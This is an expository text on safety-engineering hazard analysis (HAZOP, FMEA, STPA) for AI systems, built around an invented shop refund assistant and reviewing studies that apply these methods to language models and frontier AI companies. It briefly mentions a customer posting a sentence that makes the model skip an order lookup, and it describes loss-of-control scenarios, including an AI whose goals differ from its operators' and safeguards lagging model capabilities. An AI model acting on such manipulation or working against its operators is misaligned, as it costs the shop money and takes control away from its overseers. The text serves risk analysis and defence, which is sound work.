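HAZOP starts with a deviation and looks for both causes and consequences. FMEA starts with a component or a step in a process and asks how it could fail. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the usual steps. The team lists what each part should do and the ways it could fail to do it, which are its failure modes. It describes the effect of each and scores its severity from 1 to 10. Then it identifies the cause and scores how likely that is to occur, and identifies the controls and scores how likely they are to detect the failure. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number, or RPN:

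RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Here is one row for the refund assistant, with invented scores:

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order before requesting a refund | The model skips the lookup | The shop refunds too much | The model accepts the customer's price | Daily log | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 |

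On the detection scale, a score of 10 means that people are least likely to notice the failure, so hidden failures get higher priority. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reverses the scale, apparently by mistake, though their later paper has it right. A team that used the reversed scale would give priority to the failures that are easiest to spot.

Multiplying the scores can also rank failures in the wrong order. A failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 has an RPN of 40, while one with three 4s has an RPN of 64, so the second ranks higher even though the first might kill somebody. The product looks more precise than it is because the scores only put failures in order, and an 8 for severity isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4.

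### Why occurrence scores are weak for AI

Engineers can often measure how frequently a physical part fails, for example by running a thousand pumps and calculating the mean time between failures. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who worked on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, argues that this doesn't carry over to AI. Khlaaf explains that hardware techniques such as FMEA assume random failures, but software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and occur whenever the right conditions arise.

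How often the refund assistant skips the lookup therefore depends partly on what customers type. If a customer finds a sentence that reliably makes the model skip it and posts it online, a failure that used to happen once a month could happen a hundred times in an afternoon. An occurrence score based on last month's log would not predict that increase.

Practitioners are also unsure about the numbers. A research scientist Rismani and colleagues interviewed for the 2022 paper said of future risks, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". In the example row, changing the occurrence score from 2 to 8 would raise the RPN from 84 to 336.

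One remedy is to attach a measured frequency to each score. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) does this for a clinical process that includes machine learning. Its occurrence scale runs from "failure unlikely", for a frequency below 0.01 per cent, to "failures inevitable", above 5 per cent. Reviewers who disagree about a score are then at least disagreeing about the same quantity. But justifying the lowest score takes a great deal of testing. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 1,000 test conversations without a failure, the shop could claim only that the lookup fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. To claim less than 0.01 per cent, it would need about 30,000 such conversations, all resembling those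 of real customers.

Records from a system already in use provide better evidence. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes applying a form of FMEA to failures that monitoring software has flagged in AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. The method ranks these failures by severity, probability and exposure, and sends the most severe to a person. This is a reasonable way to decide what to deal with first, but it can't rank failures that the monitors didn't flag, so it begins after much of the work of finding hazards is over.

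Letting a language model fill in the scores doesn't remove the problem either. The 2025 review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* says language models speed up drafting and can suggest new failure modes, but it lists inconsistent scoring as a key limitation and says people need to check the results. Drafting may be more useful than scoring during a search for hazards, since a reviewer can reject a poor suggestion in a few seconds.

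Khlaaf also objects that FMEA concentrates on defects in components and misses harm caused by interactions between working parts. For example, a customer could collect several £40 refunds on one order while the lookup tool, the controller and the refund tool all do exactly what their programmers intended. The objection seems right for an FMEA of components, but a team can also list the steps of the whole refund procedure, which would include "confirm that earlier refunds leave something to refund" if someone thought of it.

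### Scoring during the search

In the usual FMEA order, the team scores each failure mode as it finds it. If it finds 20 failure modes and spends a minute on each of the three scores, scoring takes an hour of a two-hour session, and nobody is finding new failures during that hour.

Scores can also narrow the search. When a team decides that a failure is very unlikely, it has little reason to ask what else might cause it or who else it might hurt. The experts in the truck-software study who began by choosing priorities missed three threats in a similar way. A team can still agree at the start on what it most wants to protect, as those experts did, and wait to estimate how likely each failure is until the list is finished.

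The analysis of Codex shows why unlikely hazards are worth keeping on the list. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) considered whether malicious people could use the model to help build aerospace or weapons systems. It rated this hazard catastrophic, the highest severity category, but improbable, the lowest probability category, because Codex could then write only small, tightly specified pieces of code. The paper kept the hazard in its table, called for continuous evaluation of the model's abilities, and noted that the risk might increase as the model advanced. If it had left the hazard out as improbable, the next team might not have thought to reconsider it.

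### What analysts found in machine learning systems

Khlaaf and colleagues analysed Codex using something close to a preliminary system hazard analysis, rather than HAZOP or FMEA. This is a broad survey of possible sources of hazard, from applications and system design to law, defence and the economy. Unusually, they tested the model's abilities before the analysis, explaining that a risk assessment normally relies on knowledge of how a system can fail and that nobody had enough of that knowledge for language models.

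In tests, Codex handled relationships between two or three variables fairly well but struggled with four or more, and it could recommend code that used undefined functions. The hazards identified included suggesting insecure code, repeating bugs from the user's own code, producing socially biased code, and lulling programmers into missing mistakes they would otherwise have caught.

The published table is only a simplified sample, but two of its three hazards, biased completions and buggy code, are rated "Unacceptable; stop operations and rectify immediately". With controls in place, both move to "undesirable", which leaves senior managers to accept or reject the risk. The table puts each hazard, its rating, its controls and their expected effect in the same row. This is convenient for a manager making a decision, but it doesn't show whether the team discussed the controls while it was still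 looking for hazards.

For a 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies about what they thought of the methods. Each interviewee heard a five-minute explanation of FMEA, with a car tyre as the example, and then discussed it for about ten minutes. They liked the structure and could readily name failure modes, but doubted that they could find all of them. Some thought it would be hard to divide a model into functions, and one scientist said that in large models "the boundaries are not there anymore". These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of why companies might resist FMEA than of how well it works.

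For the 2023 paper, Rismani and colleagues themselves analyzed text-to-image systems. The lead author did most of the work, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors commented on drafts. The team drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who built or evaluated such systems.

| Part of the work they examined | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Filtering data before training | 22 |
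| Combining the image model with input and output filters | 14 |
| A film-maker using the finished product | 11 |

Twelve of the 22 data-filtering failures had clear social or ethical implications. The most interesting involved a filter meant to remove non-English text. The analysts realised that it might also remove new English words, or words used mainly by particular social groups, so that the finished system would understand some artists worse than others. As far as they knew, nobody had discussed this publicly. They found it by asking whether each step could fail completely, work only partly, do too much or do something unintended, which is very close to using guide words.

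A routine question led to an unfamiliar hazard, which is a good sign, but Rismani and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say it isn't comprehensive. They checked their findings against published discussions, which can show that the list includes a known problem but not how many unknown ones it misses. They also had no similar group spend the same 10 hours without FMEA. The number of failure modes depends partly on the form, since asking four standard questions about six filters will produce about two dozen answers almost automatically.

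They ran System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines who controls what, on the same three parts. Neither analysis covered the image model's internal structure, because it was hard to divide into components.

More recent work has produced longer lists of things to consider. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that links each failure mode to its causes, the signals that would reveal it and its controls. It covers data, models, tools, people and governance. It adds planning and action failures for agents, and communication failures and unexpected collective behaviour for groups of agents. Some entries are mundane, such as a change in the format of a tool's data. If the shop's order lookup started returning prices in pence instead of pounds, the assistant could refund £4,000 for a £40 kettle, and testing the language model alone would not reveal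 the fault.

The signals in such a table may be hard to find. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 800 published measures of the ethical and social effects of AI. Most assessed the model or its output, few considered interactions between parts of a system, and researchers typically considered only a narrow set of hazards for each type of harm. A team that fills in the detection column from existing measures will therefore find more signals for a biased answer than for a supervisor who has stopped reading the log.

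Hazard analysis is still recommended much more often than it is applied. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among strategies for systems built on language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) observes that, outside traditional safety-critical fields such as autonomous vehicles, most studies only discuss how hazard analysis might be applied. It proposes using language models to reduce the effort, which could help when working through the guide words takes six sessions.

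### A model without a complete design intent

HAZOP depends on knowing what a system should do. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), which uses HAZOP on machine learning components, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) both state that the method assumes risks come from deviations from design or operating intentions. This assumption fits a general-purpose language model poorly. The model's developers don't have a list of everything it should do, and as Touzet and colleagues point out, they lack a complete blueprint of its internal logic because that logic came from training rather than a designer.

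Suppose a customer tells the refund assistant that her heater smells of burning and asks if she can use it until the replacement arrives, and the model says yes. The shop's intent for the assistant covers refunds and tone but not product safety, so the answer doesn't deviate from any stated behaviour. The guide word "other than" might lead the team to ask what else the model could say, but there are millions of possible answers, and the guide word doesn't help them find the one about the heater.

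The intent itself can also be harmful. If the shop's policy denies refunds that customers are legally owed, the assistant can cause harm by following it perfectly, without any deviation. In her 2023 paper, Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what its designers intended.

One reply is to analyse everything around the model. Rismani and colleagues analysed data filters and product design, and the refund worksheet covers messages. The shop can ask what the tool does with an empty amount field without knowing why the model left it empty. This works well when a model acts through a few narrow channels, such as a refund request with only two fields. It works less well for the chat replies, where the words themselves may be harmful.

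Khlaaf responds by defining the intent for one use at a time. She borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work, such as a motorway in clear weather. For AI, she would specify the application, the people involved, the parts through which harm could arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. A model with several uses needs a risk assessment for each. She compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

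This would have helped the shop, because a list of the people involved would include customers with faulty products, and somebody might then have thought of the heater. Khlaaf wants the team to consider every category, even those that don't look risky. She offers her method partly as a correction to the Codex analysis, whose sources of hazard she now considers too general for a systematic search.

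But the shop chose its use, while the model's developer has to anticipate other people's. Khlaaf's list of application areas has 17 entries, from conservation to law, and each contains many different products. The developer can assess the common ones and restrict some others. It can also test what the model is able to do before learning what customers want it for, as Khlaaf and colleagues did with Codex. It is easier to establish what a model can do than what it should do, though the answer may change with the next version. The shop has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the developer updates the model, the messages in the shop's diagram stay the same, but the team's conclusions about one of the nodes may no longer be true.

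## System-Theoretic Process Analysis applied to software and AI

HAZOP and FMEA can miss harm that occurs when every part works, as when a customer collects several £40 refunds on one order. Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) look for commands that are unsafe in certain circumstances. They diagram who controls what, then ask how each command could lead to harm even if every part works.

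### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built STPA on STAMP, a model of accidents she published in 2004. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work "as designed", rather than with a broken component. This is a strong claim about frequency, but STPA requires only that such accidents happen often enough to be worth looking for.

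Suppose the shop's software reports an error if the payment provider takes more than 30 seconds to confirm a refund. The language model tries again after an error, and the provider pays every valid instruction it receives. Each rule is sensible, and an engineer who tested the parts one at a time would pass them all. But together they refund customers twice when the provider is slow to confirm.

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A system is safe while the people and programs controlling it keep it within certain limits, and an accident happens when their commands fail to keep it there. A broken part can cause that failure, but so can a late command, a misleading report, or two people who each think the other is responsible.

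### The four steps

The analysts begin by agreeing on losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. They also decide where the system ends. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) puts inside the boundary whatever those people have some control over. The analysts then list a few general hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside the system. For the shop, one hazard would be "the shop has refunded more on an order than it owes". The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, in this case "the shop must not refund more on an order than it owes".

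In the second step of STPA, analysts draw a diagram of the control structure. A controller is any person, team or program that gives commands, which STPA calls control actions. Control actions run down the diagram and feedback runs up it. Each controller has rules for deciding what to do and a process model, which is its representation of the state of whatever it controls. For example, a supervisor who thinks nothing is wrong because yesterday's log looked normal is relying on a process model that may be out of date.

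The third step takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard in one of four ways:

- Nobody gives the command when the system needs it.
- Somebody gives it when it does harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The last type applies only to actions that continue for a while, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. An unsafe control action always includes a context, because the same refund can be right or wrong depending on the situation. According to Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysts at this stage don't ask why the command might be given or whether a safeguard would catch it. Feltoe gave HAZOP teams similar advice.

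Only in the fourth step do they ask for causes. A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe one could fail to have its effect. John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, organises the search under four questions, which Carlucci and colleagues follow:

1. If the controller has accurate feedback, why might it still do the unsafe thing?
2. How could wrong, late or missing feedback lead it to do so?
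3. How could the right command fail to get through?
4. How could the right command get through without the process responding as expected?

STPA separates finding from fixing less sharply than HAZOP does, because its users write constraints from the first step onwards. A HAZOP team can hide the action column of its worksheet until it has examined every node, whereas constraints are part of STPA itself. This matters less when the constraints are general. For example, "The shop must not refund more than it owes" only restates the hazard and doesn't commit anyone to a remedy.

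Carlucci and colleagues write two more constraints for each hazard, one for returning the system to a safe state and one for recovering from any losses. One of their hazards is that a company's safeguards no longer match what its AI model can do. The constraint for returning to a safe state requires the system to detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model, which already specifies part of a design. If the shop's team wrote "the system must detect an overpayment and block further refunds on that order", a programmer would start wondering where to put the check. A team that wants to keep to the find-first rule could write only the simple kind of constraint until it has finished the loss scenarios, which is when Mylius turns to mitigations.

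### The refund assistant's control structure

The refund assistant already includes software called the controller, so it would help if the shop's team renamed it. "Relay" would be a good name, since the software passes messages between the customer, the model and the tools.

Suppose the team lists three losses: the shop loses money, a customer doesn't get money the shop owes them, and somebody sees another customer's personal details. From the first two losses, the team derives the hazards "the shop has refunded more on an order than it owes" and "the shop owes a refund and hasn't paid it".

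The supervisor is at the top of the control structure and can give the model new instructions or switch off the refund tool. The supervisor's only feedback is the daily log. The model is below the supervisor. It commands the lookup and refund tools through the relay and gets back order details, confirmations and errors. The refund tool commands the payment provider, which moves the money. The customer is to one side and sends the model messages. These are meant as information, but the model may treat some of them as commands.

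The drawing shows two gaps before anybody asks a question about it. The relay passes on every refund request, so nothing checks the model's decision before the money leaves. No line runs from the payment provider to the supervisor, who knows about payments only from the relay's log entries.

The team can now apply the third step to the command "issue refund". Each row has one example here, though it would normally have several entries.

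| How the command could be unsafe | Example for "issue refund" | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The model requests no refund because the shop's policy excludes one that the law requires | The shop owes a refund and hasn't paid it |
| Given | The model requests £40 on an order that the shop has already refunded in full | The shop has refunded more than it owes |
| Wrong time or order | The model repeats a request while the provider is still processing the first | The shop has refunded more than it owes |
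| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | Not applicable, because a refund is a single payment | None |

The first row covers the unlawful refund policy, which is hard to find with guide words. STPA starts from losses, so the team can find a hazard in what the shop intends to do.

Duration does matter for the supervisor's command to switch off the refund tool. The supervisor might turn the tool back on before a programmer repairs the fault, or leave it off so long that customers wait weeks for their money.

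### A loss scenario about the daily log

One unsafe control action for the supervisor is switching off the refund tool too late, after the shop has overpaid many customers. Thomas's second question is how feedback could cause this.

The supervisor reads the log at nine each morning. At ten on Monday the payment provider slows down, the relay starts reporting errors, and customers start getting their refunds twice. If this happens to 12 refunds an hour, averaging £40 each, the shop has lost a good deal by the time the supervisor opens the next log:

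12 × £40 × 23 hours = £11,040

Even then, the log may not help the supervisor. It contains only the information available to the relay, so it repeatedly shows a failed refund followed by a successful one. The supervisor could reasonably conclude that the assistant is handling a bad connection well and leave the refund tool on for another day.

The feedback is therefore late and incomplete. If the shop sent the log every hour, the supervisor would get the same wrong impression sooner. Only the provider's record shows what it has paid, and the supervisor doesn't receive it. A team following the find-first rule would write down "the supervisor can't see actual payments" and keep looking for hazards, even though the fix seems obvious.

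The other three questions produce different scenarios for the same command. The supervisor might see the double payments but believe only a manager may stop refunds. The order to switch off might not take effect until somebody restarts the relay. Or the tool might switch off immediately while the provider keeps paying refunds it has already accepted.

### What each method finds

The HAZOP worksheet already listed the repeated refund under "as well as", with a cause and a consequence. It didn't explain why the repetition could continue for a day or more, because the node was a single message and didn't include the supervisor. A team could also apply guide words to the daily log, and "late" and "part of" would identify most of the same scenario. The team would still have to connect the log row with the refund row, which the worksheet doesn't prompt it to do.

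Guide words are better than STPA for examining what a message contains. "Part of" produced a request with no amount, and "reverse" produced a refund of minus £40. STPA puts all faulty requests under "given", so a team might write "the amount is too high" and go on to the next command without considering an empty field. A team could reasonably use STPA first to find the messages that can do the most damage, then apply guide words to those.

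Neither method reliably finds the case of the customer who asks whether her heater is safe to use. An STPA team would have a reason to consider such advice if it had listed injury as a loss, but with the three losses above, it would probably miss the heater question again.

### Three analyses of frontier AI

Rismani and colleagues used STPA on text-to-image systems. Three more recent papers apply it to advanced AI models and the organisations that run them.

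Mylius, working alone on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, analysed a hypothetical AI company that uses a language model as a research assistant. The model can run experiments on confidential code, and the company doesn't know how far to trust it. He took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case. He identified six losses and 18 hazards, published four of the hazards, and then focused on one loss, the theft or leak of the company's intellectual property. The control structure includes developers, safety staff, several models and ordinary software.

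Mylius developed four unsafe control actions into loss scenarios, choosing them to show a range of causes and not because they were the worst. The causes are human (such as relying too much on one person's judgement), organisational (such as safety staff without enough authority), operational (such as a conflict between safety and deadlines), technical (a software bug) and feedback-related (the lack of any confirmation that a command has worked).

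He compared the results with the safety-case sketch, which wasn't meant to be exhaustive, and concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. His analysis also assumes that threat modelling has already produced the list of 18 hazards, so it is better evidence of how well STPA traces the causes of known hazards than of how well it finds new ones.

Barrett and colleagues, five members of a taskforce organised by Arcadia Impact, wanted a tool that other analysts could use. They worked through the parts of the simplest control loop, in which people oversee a process that contains an AI, and wrote about two dozen prompts. Each prompt links a way of losing control to a characteristic of AI. For example, operators may come to depend on a valuable system and stop correcting its mistakes, or an update may change the system in ways they don't notice.

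Barrett and colleagues tried their prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI reads suspects' chat messages and flags possible bomb threats. Their scenarios included unclear standards for good performance, slow approval of changes, misleading feedback and an AI whose goals differ from those of its operators. In some, a well-meant correction makes things worse because the operators have an outdated picture of the system. Barrett and colleagues found the prompts straightforward to use and thought many of them fitted the example. This is weak evidence, since they wrote both the prompts and the example. They acknowledge that they did not compare STPA with other methods and that no technique can guarantee finding every hazard.

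Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based their model of the company on published safety policies, technical reports and laws. Their STPA has three controllers: a safety oversight function, a software engineer and the coding agent. From eight hazards and seven control actions, they derived 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 loss scenarios. They merged the scenarios into 35 general types, including slow decisions, excessive trust, unclear responsibility, missing feedback and commands that don't take effect.

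Two related methods were applied to the same company. System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) looks for missing roles and feedback in a description of how an organisation is supposed to work. It found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies, including safety decisions for which no public document names a responsible person, though the company may have assigned someone without saying so. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for trouble that builds up from normal variation in people's work. It found four patterns, including one in which several safeguards gradually weaken together because the same pressure for speed affects them all.

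Carlucci and colleagues chose these methods over HAZOP and FMEA, arguing that HAZOP needs a clear design intent and FMEA concentrates on single components. They didn't try HAZOP or FMEA on the coding agent. Instead, they compared their chosen methods with evaluations of the AI model itself, and they report that STPA, STECA and FRAM all produced findings that tests of the model would not. That result was almost certain in advance, because a test of a model's abilities can't reveal that nobody is in charge of updating a policy. An experienced manager might have spotted the same gap without a formal method. They also had no access to a real company, so they couldn't confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice.

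### Language models as analysts

Working through every command takes patience more than insight, so it is an obvious job for a language model. Mylius argues that breaking an analysis into small, clearly defined tasks makes it easier to delegate and check. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a position paper that argues from a running example, proposes that language models carry out parts of a modified STPA while people oversee the critical steps. This is meant to save labour and make teams less dependent on highly experienced safety engineers.

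Carlucci and colleagues also used a language model to draft their 250 loss scenarios. A separate instance of the model sorted the scenarios into types, and the researchers reviewed the output. They warn that this approach can skew which scenarios people consider, and they call the result a set of candidates. Although a language model can generate scenarios easily, people still have to read them, and the team found the drafts so specific that they were hard to use until the second instance had grouped them.

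Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that does nearly all the drafting. The model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in each one or explain why it doesn't apply. They call this completeness "by construction", which is true in a narrow sense. The software ensures that the model addresses all four types of unsafe control action for every listed command, but it can't ensure that the model has listed every command or identified every loss.

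Tetteh and colleagues tested the tool with models from five companies on three conventional systems: a car's emergency braking, a drug infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. The number of unsafe control actions found differed widely between models. GPT-4o averaged 45 per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. When they repeated the runs with four of the models, the counts for a given model and system usually varied by 12 per cent or less. No safety engineer had analysed the same systems, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o missed over a hundred real problems or Claude Sonnet 4's list contained many unnecessary entries.

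The tool can also cause harm, for example by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist or by producing a confident report that nobody checks. Tetteh and colleagues therefore applied STPA to the tool. Its controllers are the language model, the software that checks the model's work, the software that compares several models, the software that decides whether a report may go out, and the engineer in charge. The hazards they found include missing records, confusion about which version of a model wrote what, and reports sent out with known errors. They turned these into eight rules for running the tool, alongside 21 rules for the analysis it writes.

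They then asked whether language models would arrive at the same rules when they analysed a description of the tool:

| Pair of models | Rules for the analysis, out of 21 | Rules for running the tool, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 12 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |

The stronger pair did much better, but both pairs had the rules in their instructions, so this did not test whether they could discover the rules independently. In a separate comparison, the weaker pair mentioned an average of 4.7 of the eight rules with no special instructions and 3.0 with the full instructions, over three runs. This suggests that the models weren't simply copying and that the score is a poor measure of how good the instructions are.

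A program scored each analysis by searching for phrases associated with each rule, so longer texts had more chances to match. When Tetteh and colleagues expanded the tool's description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, the weaker pair's score rose from three of the eight rules to all eight. They also had a language model judge whether each rule was present. Over 270 judgements, its agreement with the search program had a kappa of only 0.39, compared with 0.75 between two human coders on the recorded design meetings. Tetteh and colleagues report these weaknesses, along with an earlier result that disappeared when they repeated the experiment under stricter conditions.

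In another experiment, they wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes from the tool, such as inventing a reference or skipping a type of unsafe control action, and scored the responses from 0 to 2. The average was 1.03 without instructions, 1.05 with general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 specific rules. Anyone who uses a language model for hazard analysis should therefore tell it exactly what a good entry looks like. The scores show that the model followed instructions better, but not whether it found more of the hazards.

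### Whether STPA finds what other reviews miss

STPA's supporters argue plausibly that it finds hazards an unstructured discussion would miss. The diagram includes people and feedback that might otherwise go unmentioned, and the four types of unsafe control action make awkward questions harder to skip. The loss scenario about the daily log came fairly directly from that procedure. But the evidence from frontier AI is much weaker than the argument.

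The people who applied the method chose it because they thought it suitable, and they decided for themselves which findings were valuable. Mylius started from the safety-case sketch, so he could see what it left out as he worked. He also had months of fellowship time for the analysis. Another researcher given the same time to criticise the sketch without any method would surely have found gaps too.

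The three papers aren't independent of one another either. Fillingham co-wrote both papers on loss of control, and both teams thank Mylius for his comments. Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, reviewed Mylius's draft, and Mylius's supervisor helped write the safety-case sketch. This is normal in a small field, and expert help probably improved the work. But Barrett and colleagues cite Mylius to support the claim that STPA can find causes missed by unstructured methods, and his own evidence is one informal comparison. For systems without AI, they cite Leveson's own book.

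A long list of findings doesn't show how complete an analysis is. STPA's third step almost guarantees a long list, since a team that asks four questions about each of seven commands has 28 places to record a finding. Some entries will be routine, such as shutting down a system that is working normally. None of the three teams had an independent list of hazards to check its own against, so the share of hazards each team found is unknown. The claim that STPA is more complete than other methods depends on experiments that compare methods on the same system.

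Mylius proposes a trial that could provide better evidence. One or two people at an AI company would apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with the hazards the company had already found, and record the time they spent. The trial would be more convincing if the analysts didn't see the company's list until they had finished, and if a second group spent the same number of hours looking for hazards in its usual way. Without these controls, any additional hazards might be the result of looking a second time rather than of using STPA.

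### Effort and boundaries

The most common objection to STPA is that it takes too long. The analysis by Carlucci and colleagues shows that the time goes to loss scenarios. Their diagram had only three controllers and seven control actions, but each unsafe control action led to an average of 11 loss scenarios, for a total of 250. At five minutes each, a team would need nearly 21 hours, or more than ten two-hour sessions, to cover them all.

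Mylius replies that a team can start with its most serious loss and expand the analysis later, and that much of the control structure can be reused for other threats. He thinks someone already working in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented "at least 4 major incidents". That would be well worth their time, but Thomas co-wrote the Google report, and it is easier to recognise a defect's importance after it has caused an incident.

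Starting with one loss is sensible when time is short, but it makes the analysis less complete. A company that follows Mylius's advice should keep a visible list of the losses it hasn't analysed yet.

A second objection is that the result depends on what the analysts include in the control structure. If the shop's diagram stops at the supervisor, the team takes the daily log as given. Adding the manager who decides how much time the supervisor may spend on the assistant lets the team ask why the log comes only once a day, and they may discover that the manager has never heard of the double payments.

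Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably produce different control structures and different hazards. They reply that all qualitative methods involve such judgements, and that STPA at least records them so that others can challenge them. This is a good answer to a charge of arbitrariness, but readers can challenge the omission of a manager only if they notice it. In the two studies of AI agents inside companies, Mylius started with 18 hazards and Carlucci and colleagues with eight. Neither number is wrong, because the studies had different scenarios and purposes, but the difference shows how much analysts decide before the systematic part begins.

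The choice of losses matters even more. Each study lists six, all of them losses to the company, such as its intellectual property, its reputation or control over its own computers. Mylius notes that a full analysis might include losses to others, such as harm to national security. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that their choice appears to understate the stakes, but argue that mixing the company's losses with society's would make the analysis too diffuse to be useful. They treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level. This keeps the diagram manageable, but the first step then doesn't list injury to a member of the public as a separate loss, and the other three steps don't add losses. Someone would have to do a second analysis that starts from the public's losses.

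## Measuring how many hazards a review misses

The three teams that applied STPA to frontier AI had no independent list of hazards to check their own against. Few review teams do, because a complete list would make the review unnecessary. A team can still compare its list with later accidents, deliberately planted faults, or a second team's findings. Each comparison gives an estimate of the list's completeness, and it helps to know whether that estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

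### What to count

*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) gives unusually detailed figures from a small chemical plant in Denmark. The team analysed the plant several times while its owner designed, built and started it, and compared what each analysis found. They define completeness as the proportion of potential sources of risk, or of the actual risk measured as expected loss, that an analysis finds.

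The share of hazards found can be very different from the share of expected loss found. Suppose the refund assistant has ten hazards. Nine would each cost the shop an average of £1,000 a year, and the tenth, double refunds when the payment provider is slow, would cost £41,000. A team that finds only the nine small ones has found 90 per cent of the hazards but 18 per cent of the expected loss. The second figure is closer to what the shop cares about, but calculating it requires an estimate of the cost of every hazard, including the one the team missed. Most published figures therefore count hazards, giving trivial and disastrous ones equal weight.

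A team could also improve its completeness by writing down everything it can imagine, so Taylor and colleagues measure "discrimination", the proportion of listed potential sources of risk that turn out to be real. They put it at about 90 per cent for their own work. Pasman and Rogers report in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks* that people judged only 10 to 30 per cent of the scenarios from one automated HAZOP system to be correct and useful. A similar check would help in assessing the language models whose STPA lists differed widely in length.

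### Waiting for accidents

The most natural test of a hazard list is to keep it and see what goes wrong. After each accident or near miss, somebody checks whether the hazard was on the list. Nobody can dismiss these hazards as imaginary, but the test is slow. In a survey of offshore oil and gas operators, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, point out that 15 years of satisfactory operation isn't enough to show that a plant has no serious design problem. If a hazard causes an accident in one year out of a hundred on average, the chance of seeing no accident in 15 years is:

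0.99¹⁵ ≈ 86 per cent

A review that missed this hazard would probably still look complete 15 years later. Vague entries also make a review look better. If the list contains "payment problem", a reader who has just heard about a double refund may decide the team foresaw it.

Incidents can also make a review look worse than it was, because companies fix many of the hazards that reviewers find. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, the team finds 80, and the company eliminates 60 of those. That leaves 20 hazards the team found and 20 it missed. If they all cause incidents equally often, half of the incidents will come from hazards the team missed. Someone who looked only at incidents would conclude that the review had found half of the hazards, when it had found 80 per cent.

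A company can correct for this if it records which hazards it fixed, but it can't correct for the accidents that haven't happened yet.

### Planting faults

An organiser who doesn't want to wait can plant hazards for the team to find. Before the shop's team reviews the refund assistant, somebody could alter its copy of the design in ten places, for example by letting the refund tool accept a negative amount. If the team finds eight of the ten, the organiser assumes that it also found 80 per cent of the real hazards. If it listed 24 real ones, the estimated total is:

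real hazards found ÷ share of planted hazards found = 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30

This works only if the planted hazards are as hard to find as the real ones. They will often be easier to find, since the organiser can plant only hazards somebody has already thought of, and a change to a finished design may look out of place. The team then seems more thorough than it is. An organiser determined to outwit the team could cause the opposite error by planting hazards more obscure than most real ones.

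Planted faults also cover only what is in the documents. They can show whether a team notices a missing check in a diagram, but not whether it would think of a customer asking if her heater is safe. They are most useful for comparing teams or methods, because everyone faces the same ten faults, though the choice of faults may still favor some over others. For instance, a guide-word team may be quicker to spot a negative refund, and an STPA team quicker to spot a missing report to the supervisor.

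### Estimating the total from two teams

With a second team, reviewers don't need to plant hazards. Suppose team A finds 20 hazards in the refund assistant and team B, working separately, finds 15. Ten hazards are on both lists, so the teams have found 25 different hazards in total.

Team B's list can serve as a sample of all the hazards. Team A found ten of the 15 hazards in that sample, or two-thirds. If it was equally good at finding the rest, its 20 hazards are two-thirds of the total, so the total is 30. In general:

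estimated total = hazards found by A × hazards found by B ÷ hazards found by both

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

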